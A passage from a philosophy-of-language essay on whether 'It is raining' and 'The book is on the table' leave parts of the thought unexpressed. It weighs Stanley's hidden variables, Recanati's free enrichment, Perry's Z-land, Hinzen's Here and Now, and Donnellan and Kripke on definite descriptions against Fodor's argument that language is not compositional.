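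Martí's theory answers Recanati's argument, since it accounts for the same readings without free enrichment. But Klaus still chooses the structure by asking what Luisa could sensibly mean, because he can't hear whether the variable is there. Carston and Hall (2017), in *Contextual effects on explicature*, describe the choice as one between optional pragmatics and optional syntax, and argue that a theory of how people understand expressions needs free enrichment. The two theories may be hard to tell apart as descriptions of what goes on in Klaus's mind, but they differ over Fodor's question, because on Martí's theory something in Luisa's sentence stands for Paris.

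Her second reply is that Recanati has some of the facts wrong. She denies that "It is raining" has a "somewhere" reading, and she thinks that the variable is obligatory. On her view, then, the weatherman must be talking about some place. Several philosophers have reanalysed the case this way, as Recanati acknowledges in *It is raining*, an expanded version of his article. The obvious candidate is the whole territory that the detectors cover. "It is raining in London" can be true when half the city is dry, and "It is raining" can likewise be true of the territory if it is raining in one corner of it. Elbourne's description would also allow a smaller place, the location of whichever detector has just gone off. The weatherman can mean that place without knowing where it is.

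A small change to the story supports Martí. Suppose an electrical fault sets off the bell when no rain is falling anywhere in the territory, though there is a storm over the ocean thousands of miles away. If the weatherman said only that it was raining somewhere, he was right. But his colleagues, finding every detector dry, would tell him he was wrong. A bell that signaled only that it was raining somewhere on Earth would also be useless, because that is always true.

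Recanati could answer that the territory is part of the situation the remark concerns, not part of what the weatherman says. That answer is possible, but it is closer to Perry's account than to free enrichment. The original case therefore shows that a speaker can use "It is raining" without having a particular town or valley in mind, but it is much weaker evidence that the sentence needs no place at all.

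### Binding without a variable

A defender of free enrichment also needs to explain the cigarette sentence. Recanati thinks Stanley's inference is fallacious. The longer sentence can have a reading with a bound place variable even if the shorter one has no free place variable, because the longer sentence may introduce the variable itself.

Take "Everywhere I go, it rains." On Recanati's analysis, "rains" by itself has no slot for a place. A phrase like "in London" adds one, turning a predicate that applies to no place in particular into one that concerns London. Functions that add or remove slots in this way are called variadic, and they closely resemble the functions in Martí's account. If we write Loc(l) for the function that adds place l, the sentence has this structure:

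∀l [I go to l → Loc(l)(it rains)]

The variable l is part of what "everywhere I go" contributes to the sentence, so "it rains" on its own has no variable.

The cigarette sentence is harder for Recanati because "every time John lights a cigarette" mentions times and not places. The hearer has to supply all of Loc(l), where l stands for the place of each lighting, by enrichment alone. The result is the formula that Stanley gave for this reading, but Recanati takes it to describe the thought the speaker wants to get across, not the English sentence. Fodor thought that logical form always describes the thought.

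If hearers can add London to a thought, it isn't clear why they couldn't add something more complicated, such as a variable for a quantifier to bind. The variable would amount to *where he is at the time*, and anyone can apply that idea to several occasions at once.

Recanati also argues that Stanley's reasoning puts silent variables where they don't belong. His example is "John is anorexic, but whenever his father cooks mushrooms, he eats." On the natural reading, John eats the mushrooms his father has just cooked, so the food varies with the occasion, as the place varied with the cigarettes. By Stanley's reasoning, "he eats" should contain a silent variable for food, and so should "He's eating" when John's mother says it. Suppose she sees him chewing, without knowing what is in his mouth, and says "Look! He's eating!" Her remark makes perfect sense, and it appears to mean that he is eating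 something or other. If the verb contained a variable for a particular food, her remark should be as incomplete as "Who is he?"

Collins agrees that the binding argument proves too much, but he seems to think that "eat" may not be the best example, because it could be a transitive verb whose object has been deleted. Martí challenges the judgements about "eat" as she does those about "rain". A simpler test is "Everywhere I go, two and two make four." It would be absurd to conclude that "two and two make four" contains a silent place. Stanley can reply that places affect the truth of the cigarette sentence but not of the arithmetic sentence, since the sum is the same everywhere. This distinction is fair, but it depends on what we know about sums and rain. A silent variable in the grammar of "rain" would need support that doesn't depend on knowing that rain is local.

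Recanati has since suggested that the important question is whether the addition is optional, not whether the sentence contains an element for it. Someone who is ready is ready for something, and an enemy is somebody's enemy. The meanings of "ready" and "enemy" require the hearer to work out what or whom, whether or not the syntax provides a silent position for it. Recanati therefore does not count these cases as free enrichment. Similarly, if "rain" always required a place, the requirement might come from the meaning of the verb, even though the sentence had no separate part for the place.

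### What limits enrichment

If hearers can add elements that nothing in the sentence calls for, something must stop them from adding whatever they like. In a conversation about how people feel about their mothers, for example, a speaker can't use "Everyone likes Sally" to say that everyone likes Sally and his own mother, however obvious the topic is. Stanley can easily explain this, because the sentence has no variable in which *and his own mother* could go. Recanati, Carston and the others seem unable to explain why hearers can add *in London* to "It is raining" but not *and his own mother* to "Everyone likes Sally". Philosophers call this the overgeneration objection, because the theory appears to generate readings that sentences do not have.

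Hall (2008), in *Free enrichment or hidden indexicals?*, treats this as the main objection to free enrichment. She answers that enrichment only develops or adjusts particular parts of the sentence's meaning. *Raining in London* is a more specific version of *raining*, and *breakfast today* narrows down the time of a breakfast the speaker has already mentioned. Adding a second person whom everyone likes, however, does not make *Sally* more specific. A hearer may infer from the remark and background knowledge that everyone likes his mother too, but this would be a further conclusion from what the speaker said.

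Hall (2014), in *‘Free’ Enrichment and the Nature of Pragmatic Constraints*, takes the same approach to the broader question of how to separate what a speaker says from what she merely implies. She argues that the difference lies in how the hearer derives each, and that this also deals with alleged cases of overgeneration. The approach seems promising for the Sally examples, but it is less clear what counts as adjusting a part of the sentence. *Sally and his own mother* contains *Sally*, so someone could describe it as a development of that part. To exclude it, Hall needs a principle about which developments are possible, for example that they may make a concept more specific but may not add a second item of the same kind. Such a principle sounds reasonable, but it is hard to know in advance that it will cover every case.

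Hall also objects that the silent variable overgenerates, meaning that it allows readings the sentence doesn't have. Martí's version shows why this objection is serious. Martí's variable can take as its value any function from predicates without a slot to predicates without a slot. One such function takes "raining" to "raining in Paris", but another takes it to "raining in Paris while the museums are closed". If Luisa and Klaus have just been complaining about the opening hours, the second function may be prominent enough in their conversation to be the variable's value. But Luisa can't use "It's raining!" to say that it is raining while the museums are closed. The grammar supplies the variable but leaves its value to the situation, so something else has to explain why the value can be the first function but not the second.

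A defender of the variable can easily restrict its values to functions that add only a place. Hall could add a similar restriction to her theory, but in both cases we would want to know why people's understanding of weather sentences follows it. Stanley's original variable ranges only over places, so it avoids the problem with the museums. But it needs to be supplemented to handle other missing elements, such as the day of the breakfast, and a theory with a different variable for every kind of addition begins to look like Neale's tree. Cappelen and Lepore, in *Indexicality, Binding, Anaphora and A Priori Truth*, note that philosophers have already attributed hidden indexicals (words like "I" and "here", whose reference shifts with the occasion) to many constructions, including definite descriptions and quantifiers in general.

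Overgeneration therefore favours Stanley's theory less clearly than he supposed. It does favour his theory for sentences like the one about Sally, in which no one has found a reason to posit a variable. But where a variable exists, he too has to rely on the hearer's sense of what the speaker is likely to mean.

### Rain in Z-land

Both accounts so far agree that the Londoner's thought contains a part for London. Perry questioned this in "Thought without Representation" (1986), with a story about a small group who live in a place he calls Z-land. They never leave it or talk to anyone from elsewhere, and they have no name for it. When one of them sees rain, he says "It is raining", and the others close their windows and put off their picnics. They never listen to forecasts for other regions or ask about the weather there.

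What they say is true if it is raining in Z-land and false if it isn't. Rain on the other side of the mountains makes no difference. But their beliefs do not seem to include any idea of Z-land. A mental word for the place would have no work to do, because they never need to distinguish rain in Z-land from rain anywhere else. They see rain only where they are, and whatever they do about it they do in the same place. Their surroundings ensure that the belief and the behaviour concern the same weather, without any help from the mind. Perry said that such beliefs *concern* Z-land but are not *about* it. The account looks like this:

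- Sentence: *it is raining*.
- Thought: *it is raining*, with no concept of Z-land.
- What makes it true: rain in Z-land.

Physics provides a less exotic example. According to Einstein, whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on a frame of reference. People had true beliefs about simultaneous events for thousands of years before anyone had the idea of a frame of reference. Their beliefs concerned events in the frame they shared, roughly that of the Earth's surface, but it would be strange to say that they were silently thinking about that frame. The example makes it hard to insist that a thought must contain everything its truth depends on.

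But if the Londoner travels or reads forecasts, she may believe that it is raining in London and not raining in Paris, where she is going tomorrow. If her beliefs were just *it is raining* and *it is not raining*, they would contradict each other, and she would have trouble working out which city she needs an umbrella in. If the language of thought hypothesis is right, her reasoning has to distinguish the two beliefs by their constituents. The simplest way is for one to contain a concept of London and the other a concept of Paris.

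It doesn't follow that she has a concept of London in mind every time she looks out of the window. When she sees the rain and reaches for her umbrella, she may be no different from the people in Z-land. She can think of the city when she needs to, for instance when a friend in Paris telephones. Fodor's example would then work for some of her utterances and not for others, even if the words and the weather were the same. Asking her wouldn't settle which utterances those were, so the evidence would have to come from what she then inferred and did.

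A more recent defence, *Articulating a framework for unarticulated constituents* (2023), extends this idea to conversation in general. Speech always adds to what the situation already provides, so what people need to say depends on the situation. In Z-land, the situation always provides the place for everyone. In London, it provides the place for two people looking through the same window, but not for two people on the telephone, who will normally say where they are.

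### Whether an unarticulated part is a part

Lenny Clapp, in "What Unarticulated Constituents Could Not Be" (2002), objected to the notion of an unarticulated constituent itself. Philosophers who say that propositions have constituents usually explain what these are by reference to sentences. In "John loves Mary", John and Mary are constituents of the proposition because "John" and "Mary" stand for them, and the arrangement of the words explains how the two fit together. By definition, no element of the sentence stands for an unarticulated constituent, so it is unclear what makes it part of the proposition or what puts it in one position there and not another. Clapp returned to the problem in "Unarticulated Tension", in a collection edited by Recanati, Stojanovic and Villanueva (2010).

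The objection is strongest against someone who infers that London is a constituent of the proposition merely because the truth of the remark depends on London. The truth of the remark also depends on gravity, since rain requires it, but nobody wants to make gravity a constituent of what the Londoner says. Something more than dependence is necessary, and for ordinary constituents the sentence provides it.

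Fodor can answer Clapp's objection by appealing to mental sentences. For him, London is a constituent of what the Londoner thinks because a mental word for London occurs in her mental sentence, and the structure of that sentence puts it in the right position. Defenders of free enrichment can give the same answer if they hold that a hearer who adds London is adding a concept to a mental sentence of his own. "Unarticulated" then means only that the English sentence lacks something the mental one has. The answer works only if the language of thought hypothesis, or something close to it, is true.

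Perry cannot give this answer for Z-land, where the mental sentence has no word for the place either. The 2023 defence offers him another answer, which is that propositions are tools theorists use to classify what people say and think, and are neutral about how the words interact with the situation. When we say that a Z-lander's remark expresses a proposition with Z-land as a constituent, we are describing the conditions under which the remark is true. We aren't claiming that he, or his sentence, put those conditions together from parts. Gravity is not a constituent because we have no reason to classify his remarks by it, whereas we do want to distinguish his remarks from those of people in other places. But this sense of "constituent" is much weaker than the one Fodor needs, because a place can be part of a thought's truth conditions without being part of the thought itself.

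Vicente and Groefsema (2013), in *Something out of nothing?*, trace the need for unarticulated constituents to an assumption about structure. They say philosophers are forced to posit such constituents if they hold both that linguistic meaning leaves what is said incomplete and that complex structure comes only from the syntax of the spoken words. They suggest combining a theory of concepts with a theory in which hearers build up structure as they listen. The hearer could then add London while interpreting the words, and we would not have to start with a finished sentence and ask what is missing from it.

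### What each account does to Fodor's premises

If Stanley or Martí is right, "It is raining" doesn't support premise 3, the claim that sentences often lack counterparts for parts of the thoughts they express. On their accounts, the Londoner's sentence has an unpronounced counterpart for London, and context only gives that part a value, as it does with "he". Stanley and Martí can therefore accept premise 1, that the content of a sentence is the thought it expresses, and even the demanding version of premise 2, on which every part of the thought must have a source in the sentence.

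Free enrichment supports premise 3. It doesn't by itself establish Fodor's conclusion that language isn't compositional, because a defender of enrichment can reject premise 1 and hold, as Krempel suggested, that only standing meaning has to be compositional. A defender who follows Fodor in identifying the content of the sentence with the thought has to accept the conclusion, given his definition of compositionality. Stanley and the enrichment theorists both assume that the spoken words need completing, which Hinzen (2015) denies.

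On Perry's account of Z-land, this example also fails to support premise 3, but for a different reason. The thought has no part for the place, so it cannot have a part that the sentence lacks. The account also challenges premise 6, that a thought cannot be inexplicit about its own content. When a Londoner compares the weather in two cities, Perry can agree with Fodor that her thought contains a concept of London. Stanley and Recanati would still disagree about whether her sentence has a silent counterpart for that concept.

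## Hinzen's reply that nothing is missing

In *Nothing is Hidden* (2015), Hinzen uses "what is said" in the same ordinary sense as Stanley and Recanati, but he argues that the words and their grammar supply all of it. He therefore rejects premise 3 of Fodor's argument. He thinks that in each of Fodor's examples, either the thought doesn't have the extra part or the sentence's grammar already contributes what that part was supposed to add.

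### When to believe in a silent word

Hinzen's rule of method is that "what's not there is not there, because it's not required". Anyone who adds a silent element to the sentence or a constituent to the thought has to produce evidence for it.

The rule allows for silent elements. In "John wants to win the race", "win" has no pronounced subject, yet the sentence can only mean that John wants himself to win, even in a conversation about Mary's chances. Linguists say that the subject of "win" is a silent pronoun, usually written PRO, which has to refer to John. In "I wonder who John wants to win the race", the person John wants to win can be someone else. Linguists explain this by saying that "who" starts out as the subject of "win" and moves forward, leaving a silent trace. These silent elements are obligatory, and general principles of grammar, such as those governing movement and case, predict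 where they occur.

The place in "It is raining" has no such support, because "in London" is an adjunct and no rule of grammar requires a silent one. Like Collins, Hinzen thinks the cigarette sentence doesn't provide the syntactic evidence Stanley needs. He adds the linguist Huang's argument that a theorist who already knows what a sentence means can pair the spoken sentence directly with a representation of that meaning, which makes logical form an unnecessary step between them.

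According to *The Linguistic Properties of Weather Reports* (2020), the position for a place phrase is optional with weather verbs, so its presence in some sentences is no reason to assume it in others. But Collins doesn't think that words and grammar settle the truth conditions of a sentence without that position. Hinzen therefore also has to show that what the grammar provides is enough to make the Londoner's remark true or false.

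Hinzen applies his rule to thoughts as well. He admits that nobody has a rigorous way to identify a thought's constituents without relying on language, so he starts from the constituents of the sentence, which linguists can examine. Fodor would not start there, because if speakers choose just enough words for a particular hearer, there is no reason to expect the words to match the thought part for part. Hinzen's rule determines who has to produce evidence, but it is not evidence that the thought lacks a part for London.

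### What context can change

Hinzen can ask so much of grammar because he thinks it has a kind of meaning that words lack. The lexicon, a speaker's stock of words, supplies concepts. The word "man" supplies the concept of a man, but it doesn't determine whether the speaker is referring to one man, to men in general or to nobody in particular. That depends on the grammar:

- In "Jenny would like to be a man", "a man" gives a property that Jenny wants to have.
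- In "A man entered the room", it refers to a particular man.
- In "A man loves all of his children", it covers men in general.
- In "Man comes from Africa", the bare noun refers to the species.
- In "He ate man", it means some amount of human flesh.

Context cannot change these differences. Suppose Jenny would like to be Barack Obama, and everyone in the conversation knows it. "Jenny would like to be a man" is then true, but nobody can use it to say that she would like to be Obama.

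Context does affect what words contribute. Someone who says "Every beer is warm" at a party isn't talking about all the beer in the world. Hinzen thinks this is because what counts as beer differs from one context to another. Similarly, "Everybody went to Paris" concerns whoever counts as somebody in that conversation, not everyone alive. He predicts that if hearers ever enrich what a speaker says, they can make it more specific but can't contradict what the grammar has fixed. He also thinks they don't need to enrich it at all.

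Wolfsdorf (2017), in *Hinzen on Grammatical Reference*, finds the division less clear. Hinzen explains a certain kind of reference as the kind that grammar makes possible, and then says that the most basic function of grammar is to make this reference possible. Wolfsdorf worries that this is circular. He thinks that Hinzen can partly escape by saying that grammar lets a speaker situate the content of words in time and place for a hearer, which is the job it would have to do in "It is raining". Wolfsdorf also points out that Hinzen gets descriptive content from words alone, yet holds that a change of grammar changes the thought. Hinzen therefore needs to say what grammar contributes, if it is not a description. (Wolfsdorf doesn't discuss the weather. The objections to Hinzen that follow come from working through his examples, not from published replies, except where a critic's name goes with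 them.)

The beer example is a problem for Hinzen's reply to the enrichment theorists. If context can narrow "beer" to the beer in the house, it can presumably narrow "raining" to raining in London. Hall describes free enrichment similarly, as making the concept of raining more specific. Hinzen could say that context only settles which things a word applies to, whereas "in London" adds a relation between the rain and a city. But the beer at the party counts because of its relation to a house. If "beer" can apply to just those bottles without describing where they are, "raining" should be able to apply to just this rain. Hinzen and Hall would then disagree mainly about whether to call what hearers do enrichment.

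### A thought without London in it

In *What would it mean for natural language to be the language of thought?*, Dupre (2020) distinguishes two ways Hinzen deals with Fodor's examples. In some cases Hinzen denies that the thought contains the supposedly missing element, and in others he finds that element's meaning in the structure of the sentence.

Hinzen denies that the sentence "It's three o'clock" leaves out part of the thought it expresses. A person can say it without knowing or caring whether it is morning or afternoon. If she says it on the telephone from Hong Kong, a listener in London who doesn't know where she is can conclude only that it is three o'clock wherever she is. So there is a thought that it is three o'clock, with no part specifying the afternoon. Most speakers would agree, if asked, that they meant three in the afternoon. Hinzen replies that people will agree to many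 conclusions from what they said, and that they needn't have had those conclusions in mind when they spoke. Murphy (2016), in *Phasal Eliminativism, Anti-Lexicalism, and the Status of the Unarticulated*, defends him by comparing the sentence to a shrug. Someone may shrug her right shoulder to convey that she doesn't know the answer, but it doesn't follow that this meaning belongs to the shrug.

Hinzen says the same about rain. The Londoner is in London when she thinks that it is raining, but that doesn't mean she is thinking that it is raining in London. A passenger who wakes up on a night train and sees drops running down the window can think that it is raining with no idea which country she is in. If she then learns that the train is in Belgium, she can also think that it is raining in Belgium, and this seems to be a new thought. She doesn't need to think of the place as *here* either.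 Hinzen points out that a hearer may answer "It's raining here" with "Here? Where?", but that this would be an odd response to "It's raining". He takes this to show that "here" describes a place and that a speaker who leaves it out isn't describing one.

This removes one reason for positing a constituent, but it doesn't explain why the passenger's thought is true. Rain in Paris wouldn't make it true if the night in Belgium were dry. Something has to connect her thought with the weather outside her window.

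### The Here and Now

Hinzen makes the connection through the event of speaking. Every utterance happens at some time and place, which he calls the Here and Now of speech. He uses capitals to show that he does not mean the words "here" and "now". A speaker can assert that something was the case yesterday, but can only make that assertion now.

In English, tense relates the event a speaker describes to the time of speaking. "It rained" puts the rain before the utterance, and "It is raining" puts it at the same time. Main clauses that make a claim need a tense, so "I am stupid" is grammatical and "Me stupid" is not. "Me stupid" can appear in "Bill considers me stupid" because "considers" has a tense, which also gives the time of the stupidity. "You idiot!" has no tense, and according to Hinzen it doesn't make a claim that could be true or false.

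The word "now" is optional, and it describes a time instead of relating the event to the utterance. "It's three o'clock now" can answer the question "When is it three o'clock?", but "It's three o'clock" can't. Hinzen also describes a visit to his doctor's surgery, where he heard that the doctor's daughter had had an accident and that the doctor wouldn't be in. When the doctor walked in a moment later, Hinzen said he had just heard that the doctor was not here now, and the doctor answered, "Yes, I am absolutely not here now." Any utterance has a Here and Now, so the doctor would have contradicted himself if "here now" only repeated that fact. Hinzen thinks the doctor was rejecting "here now" as a description of what Hinzen was seeing.

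Hinzen then extends the account from time to place. "It is raining" is true just in case it is raining in the Here and Now of the speech situation, although no word in it describes the Here. On his account, the Londoner's sentence and thought match:

- Sentence: *it is raining*, in the present tense, with no element for London.
- Thought: *it is raining*, with the same structure.
- What makes it true: rain in the Here and Now of the utterance.

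Hinzen can therefore deny that the thought contains London and still hold that the grammar of the Londoner's sentence, together with the act of uttering it, ties the thought to the weather there. He denies that she describes the place, either in words or in thought. These claims would conflict only if a speaker had to describe a place to say something about it. The tense of "It rained" suggests otherwise, since it lets a speaker say something about a time without describing that time.

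The result resembles Perry's account of Z-land, but Hinzen appeals to grammar where Perry appealed to the way the Z-landers live, so Hinzen's account should also hold for Londoners who travel and read forecasts. It also meets Fodor's strict requirement that everything in the thought have a source in the sentence, because compositionality allows meaning to come from the arrangement of the parts. Hinzen notes in *What Is Un-Cartesian Linguistics?* (2014) that a grammatical relation needn't have a word of its own. "Is" marks "a dog" as the predicate in "This is a dog", but the same relation holds without "is" in "I consider this a dog".

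### Saying the missing part aloud

To test whether a thought has a supposed constituent, Hinzen puts the constituent into words and asks whether the speaker would still be saying the same thing. If *in London* was in the thought all along, pronouncing it should change nothing. He finds that it always changes something, and that the longer sentence usually entails the shorter one but not vice versa.

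He says the pattern holds because an adjunct only adds a further description of an event. Exceptions include negative sentences and "Every beer in the house is warm", which doesn't entail "Every beer is warm". Hinzen says the entailment fails in the beer example because "in the house" attaches to the noun "beer" before "every" applies to it, and not to the sentence as a whole.

With "It is raining in London", the pattern conflicts with his own account of the Here. A common way to write such sentences uses a variable e for events:

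- Raining in London: ∃e [Raining(e) ∧ In(e, London)]
- Raining somewhere: ∃e [Raining(e)]
- Raining Here: ∃e [Raining(e) ∧ At(e, Here)]

The formula for raining in London entails the one for raining somewhere, since dropping one of two conditions can't make a true formula false. But Hinzen denies that "It is raining" ever means that it is raining somewhere. "John is eating" can mean that he is eating something because "eat" is a transitive verb with a place for an object. "Rain" isn't transitive, so it has no place for a silent "somewhere". On his account, "It is raining" means that it is raining Here, which doesn't follow from rain in London. If Ben is in Paris under a clear sky and says "It is raining in London", he may be right, but he would say something false if he dropped "in London".

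Hinzen himself gives a similar example, claiming that "It's three o'clock in Vienna" entails "It's three o'clock". This looks wrong for a speaker in London, where it is two o'clock. He also says that "It's raining there" can be true when it isn't raining where the speaker is. He could reply that the two sentences must be about the same situation. If Ben is discussing the weather in London, perhaps the Here of both his sentences is London. Or he could say that adjuncts sometimes shift the place and sometimes only describe it, and that speakers can safely drop only the ones that describe it. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the test less useful, because we must already know which place a speaker means before we can say what follows from his words.

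"I've had breakfast" fits the pattern better. Recanati took the words by themselves to mean only that the speaker has had breakfast at least once in her life, so that the hearer has to add *this morning*. Hinzen answers that a person who says "I've had breakfast" isn't talking about her whole life, and that nothing in the grammar of her sentence refers to it. "I've had breakfast this morning" entails "I've had breakfast", but not the reverse, since a night worker who gets up at two in the afternoon can truly say "I've had breakfast" at three without having had it in the morning. So the thought that she has had breakfast doesn't seem to contain *this morning*.

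But the grammar doesn't explain why a breakfast from last year is irrelevant. "I've had measles" has the same structure and tense, yet it is true of a fifty-year-old woman who had measles when she was four. The difference must come from what we know about breakfast and measles, or from what the words mean. Hinzen can say that the difference belongs to the lexicon, since breakfast is a meal people have once a day. Recanati could accept this and add that the hearer uses the same knowledge to work out which period the speaker means.

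Hinzen's third example is "John has three children". Recanati says the sentence literally means that John has at least three, though the speaker is aware only of saying that he has exactly three. Hinzen holds that a speaker can make three different claims here: that John has three, at least three or exactly three. He says that "at least three" and "exactly three" each entail "three", but not vice versa, because "at least" and "exactly" are modifiers that one can drop like adjuncts.

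This can't be right about both modifiers. If "John has three children" is true of a man with four, then it is true in just the cases where John has at least three, so it and "John has at least three children" entail each other. If it is false of a man with four, then "John has at least three children" doesn't entail it, because he may have four. Dropping a modifier in front of a number isn't always safe either. "John has at most three children" is true of a man with none, so it doesn't entail "John has three children". Hinzen can still say that "three" and "at least three" express different thoughts, since people say "at least three" when they aren't sure of the number and "three" when they are. Thoughts can differ without differing in truth conditions, as Fodor agreed. But Hinzen then has to rely on when people would use each sentence, not on what the sentences entail.

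Murphy applies the test to "He took the gun out and shot John". Some philosophers say that the thought contains *with the gun*. Murphy argues that if the man used a different weapon, the sentence is true as it stands and false only if we add "with the gun". Most hearers would still feel misled, and some would probably call the original sentence false. Murphy's explanation is that they draw a conclusion the speaker didn't state. Hinzen adds that if "It's raining" could express the thought that it is raining in Paris, then "John killed Bill" could mean that John killed Bill voluntarily, and it can't. But hearers can ignore the manner of the killing in a way that they can't ignore the place of the rain. "John killed Bill" is still true if John did it by accident, whereas "It is raining" is false if the speaker is looking out at a dry London street.

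A more basic difficulty is that Stanley and Recanati claim that a speaker can sometimes use "It is raining" to say that it is raining in London. They don't claim that "It is raining" and "It is raining in London" have the same standing meaning. "He left two days ago" and "John left on 2 January" also differ in standing meaning, but they can express the same proposition on the right occasion.

The questions about "now" don't show that the thought lacks it either. If someone says "Anna has read the letter. What has Ben done?", "Ben has too" is a bad answer, although "Ben has read the letter too" is a good one. Yet "Ben has too" is a standard example of a sentence with deleted words, and Hinzen accepts that grammar can delete words it has generated. Speakers normally have to pronounce the part of a sentence that answers a question, so "It's three o'clock" would be a bad answer to "When is it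 three o'clock?" even if it contained a silent "now".

### Rain in another city

The Here is easy to identify when two people are looking out of the same window. Hinzen also considers two people in Paris watching live pictures of Hong Kong. One says "It's raining", and she means in Hong Kong. Hinzen explains that an utterance helps to determine its own context. "Raining" applies to the situation in front of the speaker and hearer, which is on a screen. Someone who overheard her from the next room would probably think of the wrong place, so she would have to add a phrase such as "in Hong Kong" for him.

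Hinzen treats Recanati's weatherman similarly. He imagines a rain detector in an unknown location. If the weatherman is in Paris, "It's raining" can be true while "It's raining here" would be misleading or false. "It's raining somewhere" would be true, but Hinzen says it doesn't capture what the weatherman means, just as "Somebody spoke" doesn't capture what a speaker means by "He spoke".

A telephone call is harder for him to explain. Suppose Anna rings from London to tell Ben, who is in Paris, that the afternoon's cricket has stopped. Ben's flatmate asks what is happening in London, and Ben says "It's raining." This is an ordinary and true answer, but the sky in Paris is clear, and neither man can see or hear any rain. If the Here is the place where Ben speaks, his answer would be false.

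Hinzen could reply that Ben should have said "It's raining there", because the speech situation doesn't supply the place. People often say "there" in such cases, but they don't have to when somebody has just asked about London. He could also stretch the Here to include the place under discussion. One of his own examples seems to require this. John is due in New York for Christmas but hasn't said when or where he will arrive. He calls from some airport and says "I have arrived" before the line goes dead. The man who took the call tells his wife, "John has arrived. But I have not the slightest idea where." Hinzen concludes that "John has arrived" means only that John arrived at the time and location of speech. That works for what John said on the telephone. But the man's remark to his wife is about an arrival at the unknown airport, not in the room where they are standing, so its Here, if it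 has one, must be that airport.

If the Here is stretched in this way, Hinzen's truth condition gives the right result for the screen, the detector and both telephone calls, but the grammar no longer fixes the place. The tense and structure of "It's raining" don't determine whether Ben means London or Paris, so his flatmate has to consider what Ben is likely to be talking about, as he would on Stanley's account or Recanati's. Hinzen could still be right that neither the sentence nor the thought has a constituent for London, but he would have to give up the claim that context plays no part in determining the proposition.

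Murphy's version leaves more room for context. He holds that grammar provides a complete proposition, which hearers may then enrich. He also corrects Hinzen, saying that people use grammar to refer to things and that grammar itself doesn't refer. On this version, Ben's flatmate could start from *it is raining* and add London. But if London is part of what Ben said, this is free enrichment in Recanati's sense, and it gives Fodor the example he needs for premise 3. If London is only something the flatmate infers, Murphy still has to explain what made Ben's answer true.

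A related problem arises when speakers are in different places. Suppose Anna says "It is raining" in London and at the same moment Ben says "It is not raining" in Paris. They aren't contradicting each other, even though Ben's sentence is the negation of Anna's. If words and grammar fixed the whole proposition, Ben would be denying what Anna said.

Hinzen has a good reply to this, which is that he is talking about utterances, not sentences in the abstract, and each utterance has its own Here. "I am hungry" and "I am not hungry" don't conflict either if different people say them. The comparison works because "I" refers by rule to whoever is speaking. No word in "It is raining" has such a rule for places, so Hinzen needs to find the rule in the sentence's structure.

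### What marks the place

English speakers have to mark time but not place. They must choose between "is raining" and "was raining", but no English verb has one form for rain nearby and another for rain far away. This also explains why the test worked less well for "in London" than it would for "yesterday". If you drop "yesterday" from "It rained yesterday", the past tense still shows that the rain came before the utterance, but if you drop "in London" from Ben's sentence, nothing shows that the rain was outside Paris.

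Hinzen answers that noun phrases indicate place, much as tense indicates time. "This man" and "that man" indicate whether someone is near the speaker or far from her, and "I", "you" and "he" distinguish the speaker from the hearer and from everyone else. Verbs and clauses contain noun phrases, so he says that referring to a time also involves referring to a place.

This could help him with "Mary danced". The sentence has a tense, like "It rained", but when said in London it can be true because Mary danced in Madrid. If tense alone brought in the Here of the utterance, she would need to have danced in London. Hinzen could say that "Mary" locates the dance, which happened wherever she was. Rain has no participant to locate it, so only the place of the utterance is left. But then hearers fall back on the Here only when the sentence gives them nothing else, and Hinzen wanted the grammar to require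 it.

The only noun phrase in "It is raining" is "it". Hinzen concedes that this "it" has little descriptive content and does little to point to anything, but says it doesn't need to, because it only completes the sentence. But if "it" doesn't locate anything, no noun phrase in the sentence supplies the place. His point that grammatical relations can hold without a word of their own doesn't help much either. In "I consider this a dog", the relation holds between "this" and "a dog", and their order shows which is the predicate. The word order of "It is raining" doesn't show the place, because it is the same whether the rain is outside the window or in Hong Kong.

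Some English speakers do use the subject of a weather sentence to mark the place. The short linguistics paper *We are 9 degrees and sunny* concludes that the pronoun in sentences like its title refers to the location whose weather the speaker is reporting. "We" presumably limits her to a place she counts as her own. With "It is 9 degrees and sunny", she could mean her own city or one on the other side of the world, and the hearer has to work out which.

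## Definite descriptions and sentence fragments as test cases

Fodor's main example, "The book is on the table," has two phrases that seem meant to pick things out, whereas "It is raining" has no phrase that could stand for London. Replies to Fodor that have trouble explaining the rain sentence may therefore work better for the book sentence. When Anna tells Ben that the book is on the table, she means the novel he lent her and the table in her kitchen. Russell's formula singles out neither. A critic of Fodor can say that the formula gives everything Anna's words mean, and that the novel is part only of what she means by them. The critic can instead say that "the" has a referring use that Russell missed, that "book" comes with a silent restriction, or that the structure of the noun phrase makes it refer to a particular thing.

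### Two uses of "the"

Donnellan (1966) argued in *Reference and Definite Descriptions* that people use phrases like "the book" in two ways. Suppose someone says "Bring me the book on the table" with a certain book in mind, and that book turns out to be beside the table. The person fetching it can still bring it back and ask whether it is the one she meant. Now suppose she gives the same order because she has heard that somebody put a book on her antique table, where nothing should go. If there is no book on the table, nobody can obey her order, because there is no other book she could have meant.

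Donnellan calls the first use referential and the second attributive. In the referential use, the speaker uses the description only to direct attention to something, and a name or another description would do as well. In the attributive use, she is talking about whatever fits the description, though she may have an opinion about what that is. Someone at Jones's trial for murdering Smith might say "Smith's murderer is insane" because Jones is behaving oddly in the dock. She is then talking about Jones, even if he is innocent. Someone else, equally convinced that Jones did it, might say the same thing because only an insane person would kill Smith so brutally. If the murderer turns out to be another man, and he is insane, the second speaker was right.

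If Anna's referential use of "the book" contributes the novel itself to what she says, her sentence has a part that stands for the novel, as "he" can stand for John, and it no longer lacks the element Fodor says is missing. But Donnellan attributed the difference between referential and attributive uses to the speaker's intentions, not to an ambiguity in "the". He thought that "Smith's murderer is insane" has the same grammar and word meanings in both uses. He admitted that he had no argument for this, though he thought the burden of proof was on anyone who disagreed.

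In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, Kripke (1977) replied that Donnellan's examples don't by themselves refute Russell. He distinguished what a speaker refers to from what her words refer to. In his example, two people see Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Jones. When one of them says "Jones is raking the leaves", she is referring to Smith, but the name "Jones" still refers to Jones. Nobody would conclude that the name has a second meaning. Similarly, when a guest at a party asks about "the man drinking a martini" and the man's glass contains only water, she refers to him, but her words may still mean just what Russell said. As a rough test for the speaker's referent, the lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* suggest asking her whom she was referring to.

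Kripke also imagined a community that has agreed to use "the" exactly as Russell described. Its members would still make mistakes about who is drinking what and would still use descriptions to talk about people they had in mind. So such uses of "the" in English aren't evidence that English differs from their language. He added that if "the" had two meanings, we would expect some languages to have a separate word for each, as many do for the two meanings of "bank".

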